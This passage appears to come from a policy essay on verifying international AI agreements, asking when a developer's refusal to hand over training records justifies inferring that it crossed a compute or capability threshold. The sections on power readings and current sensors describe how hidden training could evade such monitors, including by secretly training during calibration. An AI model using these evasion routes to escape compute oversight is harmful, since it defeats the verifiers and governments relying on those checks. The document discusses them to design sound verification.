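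The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026. In the four months since, it does not appear to have announced a fine under Article 101 or a formal demand for access under Article 92. This is weak evidence about how it will use the powers, because it must give a provider time to respond and hear the provider's answer to preliminary findings before imposing a fine. It can also ask for information informally without announcing it.

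Suppose Calder's annual turnover is $2 billion, so that a fine of 3 per cent is $60 million. As in the earlier example, a trigger finding would cost Calder $1 billion and disclosing its full records would cost $300 million. If the body can only fine Calder and may not infer anything from a refusal, Calder would rather pay $60 million than hand over the records, even if it is innocent.

If the protected offer cost an innocent Calder only $20 million, it would accept the offer to avoid the $60 million fine. A guilty Calder would still pay the fine, because a finding would cost it $1 billion. To make a guilty Calder disclose, the body would have to set the fine above $1 billion or repeat smaller fines until they totaled more than that.

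The fine would therefore leave the guilty company's secret intact, but it would give innocent companies a reason to accept the protected offer. Refusals would then come mainly from guilty companies, so an adverse inference would have a better factual basis. The fine and the inference can support each other, provided the body announces its finding that Calder broke its duty to cooperate separately from any inference it draws from that breach.

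The Act also contains a presumption that applies whether or not a provider refuses to disclose evidence. Under Article 51, a model whose training used more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". It then counts as posing a systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties of testing, security and incident reporting. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

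This presumption has a firmer basis than one drawn from silence. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, though the relationship is loose, whereas a company may refuse to disclose records for many reasons unrelated to what it trained. The presumption also applies equally to developers that cooperate and those that do not. At the rate in the Calder example, 2,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 58 days, and the provider would have to notify the Commission whether or not anyone had asked.

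But it is usually the developer that counts the operations. If a developer withheld the total or reported it as 9 × 10²⁴, the Commission could not rely on Article 51 until it had better evidence. It could still classify the model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. To get the true total, the Commission would probably have to ask the developer for its records under Article 91.

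## Whose refusal counts

The EU's AI Office can demand records directly from a company because EU law binds the company. The body in the Calder case had to go through the host state, which did not pursue the request after Calder refused. Calder and the state both failed to produce the records, possibly for unrelated reasons, and the body has to decide which failure it can draw an adverse inference from, and against whom.

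Writers on AI verification tend to treat a country and its companies as a single party. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests in a footnote that a party's refusal to cooperate could create a presumption that it broke the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or could itself be a procedural violation. The nuclear comparison is imperfect, because the IAEA's Board treated Iran's lack of cooperation as a breach without presuming that Iran had diverted nuclear material. The Iranian government also owned the nuclear programme it was refusing to cooperate on, whereas Calder owns its chips itself.

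### The duty to answer belongs to states

Article 13.1 of the WTO's dispute rules lets a panel seek information from "any individual or body", provided it first informs the government concerned. But only WTO members have a duty to answer, so a bank or a rice importer that ignored the request would not break a WTO rule.

Private bodies that do answer may attach conditions. According to the WTO's index of rulings, arbitrators in a dispute over an American copyright exemption asked American royalty-collecting organisations for information. One sent part of it, on condition that its lawyers could first check any proposed public document, which the arbitrators thought might include their own award. They decided not to use the information, partly because accepting such conditions could make evidence harder to get in later cases.

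Under an AI agreement on this model, the body could write to Calder, but only the host state would be obliged to answer. The agreement should therefore require the host state, from the start, to have a domestic law that makes companies hand over their records. Otherwise a government could join, leave its companies free to refuse, and truthfully say that it has no records to give.

Funding a company does not by itself give a government control of the company's records. In the dispute over plain tobacco packaging, Ukraine and the Dominican Republic wanted the panel to obtain research data from Australia. The panel declined, partly because it could not assume from the public funding of the research that the Australian government had the data. Likewise, a grant to Calder would not give the host state control of Calder's job records. A legal power to demand them would come much closer to control,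 since a government that could get a court order and never asks for one is choosing to leave the body without the evidence.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on when states are responsible for breaking international law. The starting point is that a state does not answer for private conduct, even by its own citizens and companies. Four exceptions could matter for AI developers:

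- Under Article 4, the acts of state organs are acts of the state. A laboratory inside a defence ministry would qualify.
- Article 5 covers companies that exercise governmental authority under national law. A private railway with police powers acts for the state when its officers arrest a passenger, but not when it sells tickets.
- Article 8 covers companies that act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
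- Under Article 11, a state can make private conduct its own by acknowledging and adopting it.

Under Article 8, a state is not responsible for a company's conduct merely because it owns the company. When an Iranian state oil company seized property, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal did not hold Iran responsible, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases the tribunal attributed a company's conduct to Iran because the government had used its stake to bring about a particular result. So a government that owns most of an AI laboratory is not automatically responsible for the laboratory's refusal, but it would be if a minister had told the managers not to reply.

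Attribution determines who has broken the agreement, but not what happened on the chips. Calder's refusal could legally count as the host state's act even though no official had seen the job records. The body therefore has to base any inference about the training run on what the people who refused knew.

If none of the exceptions applies, the state may still be responsible for its own inaction. Varga (2020) explains in *Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government* that the state is then responsible for failing to prevent or redress the private conduct, not for the conduct itself. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that Iran had at first failed in its duty to protect the embassy, and that the occupation became Iran's own act once its leaders endorsed it and decided to continue it. A host state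 that merely leaves Calder alone resembles Iran before that endorsement, but it would resemble Iran afterward if its government announced that Calder's refusal was now national policy.

The court returned to private conduct in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) reports the court's conclusion that a state may breach its obligations by regulating private actors inadequately. Slaughter and May's *ICJ advisory opinion on States climate related obligations* gives the example of a state that fails to regulate greenhouse gas emissions when it has a duty of due diligence. The opinion is not binding, and it applies states' existing duties to protect the climate. An AI agreement would have to create the equivalent duty for training runs.

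### Four kinds of refusal

No court has applied these rules to AI records, so the answers in the table are reasoned from the general law.

| Who refuses | Who controls the records | Who owes the duty to produce them | Against whom an inference could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, while the state tries to compel it | The developer | The state under the agreement, and the developer under domestic law | The developer |
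| The state, which forbids a willing developer to answer | In effect, the state | The state | The state, but often not about the training run |
| Both | Both | The state, and the developer if domestic law requires it | Both, with care not to count one reason twice |
| A cloud provider | The provider, though the developer may have its own logs | The state where the provider operates | Nobody, unless the developer or a state is behind the refusal |

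**The developer refuses and the state tries to compel it.** The host state takes Calder to court and wins an order for the protected answer, with a fine for each day of delay. Calder pays the fines and stays silent. This makes its refusal stronger evidence, because few innocent companies would keep paying to avoid such a limited disclosure. But the refusal is not evidence of what the host state's officials know.

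Whether the host state has broken the agreement depends on the wording. If it promised to *ensure* that companies produce records, it is in breach, however hard it tried. If it promised to take all reasonable measures, it has probably complied. The second wording is easier on honest governments but easier to abuse, since a government could bring a weak case, ask for a trivial fine and let the appeals run for two years. The body would have to examine what the government asked the court to do, and how quickly it asked.

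**The state forbids a willing developer to answer.** Here Calder has the files but the government decides who sees them, so an inference against Calder would punish it for obeying the law. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1958, a Swiss holding company was suing to recover property that the American government had seized during the Second World War. A judge ordered the company to produce a Swiss bank's records, but Swiss authorities forbade it. The Supreme Court held that the judge should not have dismissed the case, because the company had tried in good faith to comply, but added that the trial court might still be justified in drawing unfavourable inferences about particular events. Such inferences are easier to accept against a company that brought the lawsuit than against Calder, which is defending itself.

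Calder's willingness to share its records is weak evidence that it stayed under the limit, because a guilty developer could safely make the same offer if it expected the government to block their disclosure. The body could test the offer by asking Calder to deposit a digital fingerprint of the records now, so that Calder could not alter them unnoticed before the ban was lifted.

The body might also hear from Calder's staff. Baker and colleagues propose narrowly limited, confidential whistleblower programmes and consider how to protect whistleblowers from states that want to silence them. These programmes need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

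**Both the host state and Calder refuse.** This is close to the original story, except that the host state failed to act rather than openly refusing. The body can hold the host state responsible for doing nothing and consider separately what Calder's refusal suggests. It should not treat the two as independent evidence, because the government may be protecting a company that asked for its help.

The government's refusal adds evidence only if its officials know what the job records show, so the body should ask whether any of them has examined the records. A government that has read them and will not say how long the longest run lasted gives more cause for suspicion than one that has not read them.

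**A cloud provider holds the records.** If Calder had rented its chips from a company in another country, that company would know how much computing Calder used, but perhaps not what for. If the provider refused to share its records, the most likely reasons would be its contract with Calder and its promises to other customers, neither of which suggests that Calder trained a forbidden model.

The body could separate the provider's reasons for refusing from Calder's by asking Calder to waive confidentiality. If Calder agrees and the provider still refuses, the body has no basis for an inference against Calder. If Calder does not agree, the refusal is effectively Calder's. This test does not work when one company is both developer and provider, as Google is when it trains models in its own data centres.

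Sometimes a formal request is enough to get data from a private holder. In the tobacco dispute, the Dominican Republic said it could not get some data from private entities without a ruling from the panel. The panel made the request on 20 November 2014, and the Dominican Republic delivered the data 22 days later. An AI body should make a formal request before it draws any inference from a provider's silence.

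### Domestic law as an excuse

A government that forbids disclosure will probably cite a law, as Turkey did when it withheld its rice certificates. But under Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform a treaty. Otherwise any government could escape a treaty obligation by passing a statute. The United States never ratified the convention, but the principle also binds it as customary law.

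The principle is much older than the convention. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany for turning the steamship *Wimbledon* away from the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal, and Germany could not close it by relying on its own neutrality orders. A federal government cannot use its constitution as an excuse either. In 1999 the International Court of Justice told the United States to take all measures at its disposal to hold off an execution in Arizona, although the decision lay with the state's governor.

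Article 46 contains a narrow exception for a state whose consent to the treaty manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. It would not help a government that joined properly and later wanted to avoid disclosure. Governments that want broader exceptions have to negotiate them into the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets an inspected state take account of its constitutional duties on property and searches, but forbids it to use them to conceal a violation.

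Article 27 stops a law from justifying a breach, but the law can still explain the refusal, and an adverse inference depends on that explanation. China's Data Security Law, for example, forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. If a host state had a similar law that covered disclosure to the body, and never gave approval, the law would block innocent and guilty developers equally. A refusal under it would then be no evidence of a long run, though the state would still be in breach. A government order that applied only to Calder, and came a week after the body asked about Calder, would be much more suspicious.

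### The right to silence

Even when the refusal is clearly Calder's own, the company can object that silence should not be used to convict anybody, because the accuser has to prove the charge and the accused doesn't have to help. Amnesty International went further in John Murray's case before the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that an inference from silence is itself a form of compulsion because the accused must either speak or supply evidence against himself by not speaking.

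Police in Northern Ireland had found Murray coming down the stairs of a house where the IRA was holding a man captive. The IRA had forced the captive to record a confession, and he testified that he saw Murray pulling the tape out of a cassette. Police later found the tangled tape. Murray never explained his presence to the police or at his trial, and the judge drew strong inferences from his silence.

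In *John Murray v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the court held that these inferences were fair. A conviction may not rest "solely or mainly" on silence, but a court may consider silence when the evidence clearly calls for an explanation the accused ought to be able to give. The judges relied on several safeguards. The police had warned Murray, the prosecution had to make out a prima facie case, and the trial judge could decline to draw an inference and had to give reasons that an appeal court could review. Murray won on another point because the police had denied him a lawyer for the first 48 hours, when he had to decide whether to speak.

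The British courts required direct evidence that, together with legitimate inferences, could prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. This test would favour Calder, because the body has no direct evidence that any single run was too long. International criminal law protects silence even more strongly. The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, bars judges from considering an accused person's silence when deciding guilt.

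But unlike Murray, who was questioned in a police station, Calder is a company with a set of files. Later in 1996, in *Saunders*, the European Court of Human Rights said that the right not to incriminate oneself mainly protects a person's will to remain silent, and does not cover material that exists independently of that will, such as blood samples or documents that police obtain with a warrant. Calder's job records exist whatever its managers choose to say. The distinction is not entirely clear, because in 1993 the same court had ruled for a man named Funke, whom French customs officers had prosecuted to make him hand over bank statements.

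EU competition law gives companies a narrower right. In *Orkem* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission could make a company suspected of joining a cartel produce documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers helped to prove the case, but could not make it admit the infringement. Under that approach, the body could demand Calder's records or ask how long its longest job ran, but could not ask whether it had broken the agreement. A question about whether any model received more than 10²⁴ operations is harder to classify, because the answer is a fact but might also amount to an admission. The body could avoid the problem by having an expert work out the answer from the records. American law gives companies even less protection, because the Supreme Court has denied corporations the privilege against self-incrimination since 1906.

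Individuals keep a fuller right to silence than companies, even in business cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-481/19* (2021) concerned DB, whom the Italian market regulator Consob had fined €300,000 for insider dealing. Consob fined him another €50,000 for failing to cooperate, after he repeatedly postponed a hearing and then declined to answer questions. The court held that regulators may not penalise an individual for refusing to give answers that could establish his or her liability for a crime, or for an offence with penalties of a criminal nature. It declined to extend the weaker rule for companies to individuals. But the right to silence does not excuse someone who refuses to attend a hearing or uses delaying tactics.

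An adverse inference against an individual may therefore be lawful where a fine for silence is not. An AI agreement could allow fines against Calder for withholding its records, but it would need to be more careful with an engineer who refused an interview.

### A trigger finding is not a conviction

The usual reply to the fairness objection is that a trigger finding establishes only that a run crossed a threshold, so that training stops while someone checks. It does not declare anybody guilty of a crime. Aviation regulators did not have to convict Boeing of anything before they grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes. The reply is convincing if the only consequence for Calder is a temporary pause that it can end by accepting the protected offer.

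The case for an adverse inference is weaker when the finding leads to punishment. According to eucrim's *CJEU delivers landmark judgment on right to silence in administrative punitive proceedings*, EU authorities must respect an individual's right to silence in administrative proceedings that may lead to sanctions of a criminal nature or produce evidence that prosecutors may later use against that person. A penalty labelled administrative can still count as criminal. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights treated a €6 million Italian competition fine as criminal for the purposes of a fair trial, although the defendant was a company. A trigger finding that automatically brought a large fine could be treated the same way.

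Prosecution is the more likely problem. A host state would probably enforce the agreement by making forbidden training a crime, so engineers who answered the body's questions might incriminate themselves. They might stay silent on a lawyer's advice rather than because of anything in Calder's records, so the body should not count their silence as a refusal by the company. The agreement could also bar prosecutors from using what individuals told the body, which would remove one innocent reason for staying silent.

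The reply is weakest when the consequences are worse than a criminal sentence. If the finding led another government to bomb Calder's data centre, the lack of a conviction would not make the harm any less serious. Calder would have a strong claim to at least the safeguards that Murray had, including an appeal, before anyone acted.

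## Whether a refusal can show that a threshold was crossed

Before anyone acts against Calder, the body needs an argument that leads from the refusal to a forbidden training run. That argument has six premises:

1. The developer had a duty to produce the evidence.
2. The developer had the evidence.
3. It had no good excuse left once the body had offered protected disclosure.
4. A developer that had stayed under the threshold would probably have accepted that offer.
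5. The evidence would have settled whether the developer crossed the threshold.
6. Other evidence also suggests that it did.

If all six conditions hold, the developer probably crossed the threshold. The duty, the possession of the records and the lack of an excuse mainly make the inference fair. How likely the inference is to be true depends more on how compliant developers behave and on the rest of the evidence.

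### Testing the premises

Calder owed the body no answer, because only its host state joined the agreement, but a refusal can still be informative. The owner of a used car doesn't have to let a buyer start the engine, but the buyer learns something if the owner refuses. Companies often ignore voluntary requests, though, so a legal duty to answer would make a refusal better evidence and fairer to use.

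Calder admits that it has job records, but they may not contain the total number of operations, which is what the body wants. They might show only which chips each job used and for how long, and someone would have to estimate the operations from that. The body should infer nothing from Calder's failure to produce a total it never calculated. But Calder has also refused to let an expert see the records and calculate a total, and the body can still count that refusal against it.

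Even after the protected offer, Calder may also have an excuse that it is not free to explain. A contract with the host state's army might forbid Calder to admit that the contract exists, and Calder would then look like a company with no excuse. The host state could confirm the contract in confidence to a cleared expert, who would still have to check that the army's job was not a forbidden run. If the host state refused, the body could not tell whether Calder was hiding a contract or a violation, and it would do better to announce that it could not verify compliance.

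The inference depends mostly on the premise that a compliant developer would have accepted the offer, and there is little evidence for that premise. No international body has made an AI developer such an offer. The nearest examples are voluntary. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a research group that tests AI models, examine part of a risk report using unpublished documents. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the terms, which included a mutual nondisclosure agreement and let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing from the review. So at least one leading developer will show confidential evidence to an outsider on terms it can control, but Calder would have much less control over an expert who reported to a body that included rival governments.

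The body could gather better evidence itself by making the protected offer every year to a random selection of developers and recording how often they refuse when nobody suspects them. If two out of 50 refused, refusal by a compliant developer would look rare, although with so few cases the true rate could still be above 10 per cent. An accused developer might also refuse more readily than one facing a routine check, because its lawyers would be more cautious.

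Calder could argue that its records would not have settled whether it crossed the threshold. Whether that is true depends on the kind of threshold. Job records come close to establishing how much compute a developer used, but test results often leave it unclear whether a model has a given capability.

A refusal needs other evidence alongside it, but the two can be strong enough together even if each is too weak alone. In the earlier worked example, a shortage of customer invoices made a violation 60 per cent likely, and refusing the protected offer raised that to 92 per cent, provided the shortage and the refusal did not share an innocent cause. Against Calder, the body has only the electricity records and the tip about the cabling, which show that training was possible. It has not asked Calder's customers what they bought.

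On these facts, the argument against Calder fails. No law obliged the company to answer, the body never ruled on the company's objection or ordered it to produce anything, and the other evidence is thin. The body and the host state could probably fix all of these problems within a few months, if the host state were willing.

### What missing logs can show about compute

A finding under a compute threshold depends on how many operations went into training a model. Job records contain most of what an expert would need to estimate that number, but the expert cannot assume that the chips ran at top speed, because they seldom do during training. At the full rate, Calder's 2,000 chips would need about six days to perform 10²⁴ operations, and at half the rate they would need nearly twelve. A week-long job could therefore have fallen short of the threshold, so the body cannot find a violation if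 it infers only that one job lasted a week.

Whether a run crossed the threshold can also depend on how operations are counted. Developers often make chips repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that a data-centre operator declares as 10²⁵ operations although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. On a smaller run, Calder might honestly count 0.8 × 10²⁴ operations while an inspector counted 1.2 × 10²⁴. Unless the agreement specifies which count applies, they could disagree about whether Calder crossed the threshold even with complete records.

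These problems matter mainly for runs near the threshold. Suppose one training run had used all of Calder's chips for nineteen days. It would have exceeded 10²⁴ operations even if the chips ran at half speed and a third of the operations were repeats that did not count. An inference about compute is therefore safest when the other evidence is consistent with a run far above the threshold.

Power readings can corroborate an inference, but only to a limited extent, because the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) took measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to find out how much hidden computing a perfect power meter could fail to rule out, as a share of the most computing the machine could do in the number format its operator has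 declared.

In the worst case, the share of the machine's capacity available for hidden work was 1.16. The share can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. That figure is a cautious upper bound, but a schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work could hide at least 0.41 of capacity. The bound fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions Kimpson and colleagues considered, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work under known conditions.

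If those shares held for Calder's chips, power readings alone could miss 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations in twenty days, which is enough for a violation. The tightest restrictions would reduce that to about 2 × 10²³, well below the threshold. But nobody can repeat Calder's declared work without its code and data. A developer's refusal to cooperate therefore makes the readings less useful while increasing the body's need for them.

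Sensors that recognise the type of work a chip is doing may help more. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle and while it ran an existing model. A program fitted only to these permitted patterns then flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways.

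The method depends on a clean recording of permitted work, and an operator could spoil that recording by secretly training while it is made. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The experiment also used only one chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to evade the detector.

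Suppose that reliable sensors of this kind had been in place before the dispute and showed training on all of Calder's chips for fifteen of the twenty days. Even at 40 per cent of full speed, the chips would have performed slightly more than 10²⁴ operations. The body would then need to infer from the refusal only that the training went into a single model rather than several. At present it would also have to infer that the chips were training at all and that they did so for long enough.

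*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a way to check whether a developer crossed a threshold. A special processor would attach a receipt to each intermediate result of training, and inspectors could add up the receipts from a model's random starting point to its final weights. If operators had to use such hardware, every compliant one would have receipts, so a developer that refused to show them would have few innocent explanations. The receipts would also reveal whether a developer had split one long run into twenty daily jobs.

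### Why missing test results show less about capability

Suppose instead that the agreement bans any model that can do the work of an AI researcher without help, and Calder refuses to hand over its test results. The body might infer that the results were bad for Calder, but it would still have to decide what they showed about the model.

A test result depends partly on how much effort the testers put in. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of difficult tasks for the UK's AI Security Institute. They varied the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) that each attempt could use. On the five sets outside cybersecurity, they allowed 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as testers usually do. Larger token budgets substantially improved scores in several fields, including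 cybersecurity and mathematics.

Newer models usually did better with the large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may increasingly understate what the best models can do. McFadyen and colleagues also kept their methods deliberately simple, and a more determined tester might get higher scores. Calder could therefore have a file full of failed tests for a model that had crossed the threshold, and could mislead everyone even by handing it over honestly.

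A developer may not know whether its own model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. Most of the company's tests for this had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR pointed out that the most reassuring answer employees could give to the main question was that the chance was below 50 per cent. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the model's months in public use.

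Later models have not made the judgement easier. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. In November, METR (2026) published observations on the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it had tested with some information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

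According to the system card, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for the model and used simulated people. If Anthropic had withheld the score from an international body, the body might have correctly inferred that it was in the threshold range. That inference could still have been misleading, because the score did not show that the model could manipulate real people.

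A refusal to share test results therefore supports only the conclusion that the developer expected them to look bad. To learn more, the body has to test the model, so it should ask for access to the model as well as the files. If Calder refused to allow tests even on its own premises, the body could reasonably suspend work on the model, but it should describe the suspension as a precaution.

The agreement could give a missing result a clearer meaning by defining the threshold as a score. It might, for example, ban models that solve at least half of a secret set of research tasks, using no more than 50 million tokens per task. A developer that had run the test would then know whether its model had crossed the threshold, and so would an expert who saw the result. But developers would have a reason to train models that failed this test and were otherwise just as capable.

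### What experts would halt for

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Not everyone answered every question.

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
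| Companies should pause development if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| Nobody should use a compute threshold alone to decide that a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute thresholds should help identify systems that need more scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Capability thresholds should help determine whether to pause development | 0.50 |

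A red line here means a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards the company has. The experts were much more willing to stop development over a red line than over an ordinary capability threshold, on which they were unusually divided. Support for a pause at an ordinary threshold rose to 0.83 when the company could not put adequate safeguards in place.

The experts' main reason for halting development would be dangerous capabilities, which are the hardest thing to infer from a refusal. Compute is easier to infer, but the experts would use it mainly to decide which models need a closer look. If they are right, refusing to produce training logs should usually lead to an inspection, and a long halt should wait for tests of the model.

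Participants disagreed even about using compute thresholds for closer scrutiny. Those from companies leaned slightly against it, with an average of −0.17, while everyone else averaged 0.79. Schuett and colleagues did not ask what should happen when a company refuses to produce evidence, and the experts answered two years ago, when models were much weaker.

### Four hard cases

Suppose Calder hands over its logs but withholds its model weights. Under a compute threshold, the body should infer nothing from that alone, because the logs address whether Calder crossed the threshold and the risk of theft explains the refusal. The weights could still help check the logs. Baker and colleagues discuss having a verifier repeat a small part of the declared training to see whether it produces the declared result. An expert could do this inside Calder's data centre, so the weights would never leave. If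 Calder refused that too, the body would have only Calder's word that the logs were genuine.

In another case, a rival government asks for the evidence because it wants Calder's engineering methods. Its motive does not change what the chips did, but it gives an innocent Calder a good reason to refuse. The body can test the motive by offering the rival only the expert's yes-or-no answer. A government worried about the threshold should accept that answer if it trusts the expert, while one that wants secrets will keep asking for the records. The agreement could also require any government that complains to let the same expert answer the same question about one of its own data centres. This would discourage attempts to obtain secrets, but also some honest complaints.

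When a developer says it has deleted its logs, what matters most is when it deleted them. Deleting them the day after a request is highly suspicious, but deleting them on a schedule that began years earlier proves almost nothing. An agreement might even encourage early deletion. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could keep sensitive content, such as medical records or what customers type, confidential by storing data for only a short period, perhaps days, especially when checks find no discrepancies. Cost is a poor excuse for deleting even this content, because they estimate that storing usage data adds around 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of processing it.

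The agreement could let operators delete the content quickly but require them to keep, for several years, a minimal record of which chips each job used and when. The body could then penalise a developer for a missing record without guessing what it contained.

An adverse inference is badly suited to the most urgent case, a run that is still under way. If Calder's run has reached 0.7 × 10²⁴ operations when the body asks about it, it is still legal, and accurate records would show that. At full speed it would cross the threshold in less than two days. Scher and colleagues' draft allows at least six days for clarification and the arrival of inspectors, so even a run that began on the day of the complaint could cross the threshold before they arrived.

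The body would therefore need the power to suspend a run while it asks questions. Calder could save the unfinished model and resume later, so a mistaken suspension would delay training without losing the work already done. The body could also suspend the run without claiming that anyone had crossed the threshold.

### When one refusal stops everyone

Calder's agreement bans particular training runs, so a finding against Calder stops only Calder's training. If an agreement instead required every developer to stop once any one of them had crossed the threshold, Calder's refusal could halt training at companies that had opened all their records.

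Using the inference to justify a general halt would be much harsher than its uses in arbitration or at the World Trade Organization. Turkey and the buyers in *Dresser-Rand* had withheld the evidence themselves, and the inference counted only against them. A general halt would also apply to Calder's rivals, who could not rebut the inference because they do not have Calder's logs.

A general halt would also give weaker developers a way to harm stronger ones. Suppose a three-month halt would cost Calder $50 million and the leading developer $2 billion. If Calder was a year behind, it might be glad to refuse, however it had used its own chips. A government whose companies were behind might encourage it. This motive would lead compliant developers to refuse more often, so a refusal would be weaker evidence that a threshold was crossed.

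A refusal is evidence about one company's chips, and the body should find out what happened on them before it stops other developers. Supporters of a general halt could reply that when one developer crosses a threshold, others are probably close behind, so stopping one is not enough. That is a good argument after a proven crossing, but a refusal leaves open whether a crossing occurred.

Three narrower responses would put most of the cost on the company that refused.

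| Response | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | Send an expert to the site and collect more evidence from suppliers and customers | The host state may keep the expert out |
| Short suspension | Stop Calder's large training runs for, say, 30 days | A guilty developer may simply wait |
| Halt for the refuser alone | Stop those runs until Calder gives the protected answer | Calder may already have the forbidden model |

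Closer inspection should usually come first, because it is the only one of the three that can reveal what happened. A short suspension gives the inspectors time and stops Calder from using the delay to train further. A halt that lasts until Calder answers puts more pressure on it, but also benefits its competitors, whose governments would then have a reason to make weak accusations. The body should require solid supporting evidence before ordering such a halt.

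### How sure the body should be

The less harm a response would do to an innocent developer, the less certain the body needs to be before using it. Let *p* be the probability that Calder crossed the threshold, *F* the cost of halting it if it did not, and *M* the cost of failing to halt it if it did. The body should act when the expected cost of missing a crossing is greater than the expected cost of a false halt:

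*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Rearranging gives *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If a missed crossing is four times as bad as a false halt, the body should act when the probability is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If a false halt is four times as bad as a missed crossing, the probability must be above 80 per cent.

In the worked example, a bar of 20 per cent would allow a halt after any refusal, even a refusal to provide the full records. But the starting estimate was already 20 per cent, so it would have been at the bar before the body asked the developer for anything. With a bar of 80 per cent, the body could act only if it had both the refused offer and the other evidence.

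The probability of guilt needed to justify a response should depend on the response. An inspection that does 1 unit of harm to an innocent developer, but prevents 19 units if the developer is guilty, is worthwhile when the probability of guilt is above 5 per cent. A mistaken general halt would do far more damage than a mistaken halt for Calder alone, so it should require a higher probability unless it would also prevent much more harm.

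People disagree enormously about how bad a missed crossing would be. Someone who thinks that superintelligence could kill everyone might judge it 999 times as bad as a false halt, which makes the probability required for a halt 0.1 per cent. The body would then have to halt almost any data centre with enough chips, and it would hardly matter whether the operator had refused anything. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated might never want a halt at all.

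The rule compares only halting with doing nothing, but checking the records first is often better. If the run is over and an expert could check them in an afternoon, the body loses little by waiting. It risks only the harm that might happen during the delay, which is usually much smaller than the total harm from a missed crossing. The harm during the delay could be large if Calder was about to release the model or copy it to another country.

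Governments should also consider how mistakes would affect membership. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a limit on training compute that members have no technical means of enforcing on each other. Great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and an agreement that left them too little sovereignty would make violations more likely. Finke recommends allowing states to withdraw on four months' notice. If the body wrongly halted a country's leading developer for six months, the country could leave before the halt ended.

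Developers face a similar calculation, which the online essay *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* illustrates with invented numbers. In its example, a developer gains 0.28 from membership, after subtracting the burden of following the rules, and would lose 1.46 if sanctioned. An honest developer would therefore be better off outside the agreement if its chance of a mistaken sanction was above about 19 per cent.

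A false halt does more harm if it drives member states away. If those departures raise the harm from 1 unit to 3, and a missed crossing still does 4 units of harm, the probability of a crossing needed to justify a halt rises from 20 to 43 per cent. Missed crossings also drive states away, because few governments will hold back while they believe a rival is cheating. Nobody can yet measure which effect is larger. Clearing innocent developers quickly would reduce the departures caused by false halts without increasing those caused by missed crossings.

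### A model procedure

No existing agreement sets out a complete procedure for drawing an inference against an AI developer. One that met most of the objections could work as follows, with Calder as the example:

1. The body sends a request to Calder and its host state. It identifies the chips and the twenty days, and asks whether any model received more than 10²⁴ operations of training on them. It also summarises the evidence that prompted the question.
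2. Calder has five days to answer, object, or propose another way to answer. An independent official keeps a record of the exchange.
3. The body rules on any objection. If it rejects the objection, it orders Calder to let one expert find the answer on Calder's premises, and the host state has to enforce the order.
4. If Calder disobeys, the body warns it of the exact inference it is considering and allows five more days for a reply.
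5. The body may then infer that the expert's answer would have been yes, if other evidence supports this. It gives its reasons and an estimate of the probability, and makes a separate finding that Calder broke its duty to cooperate.
6. The body chooses a response to match that probability. No other developer has to stop.
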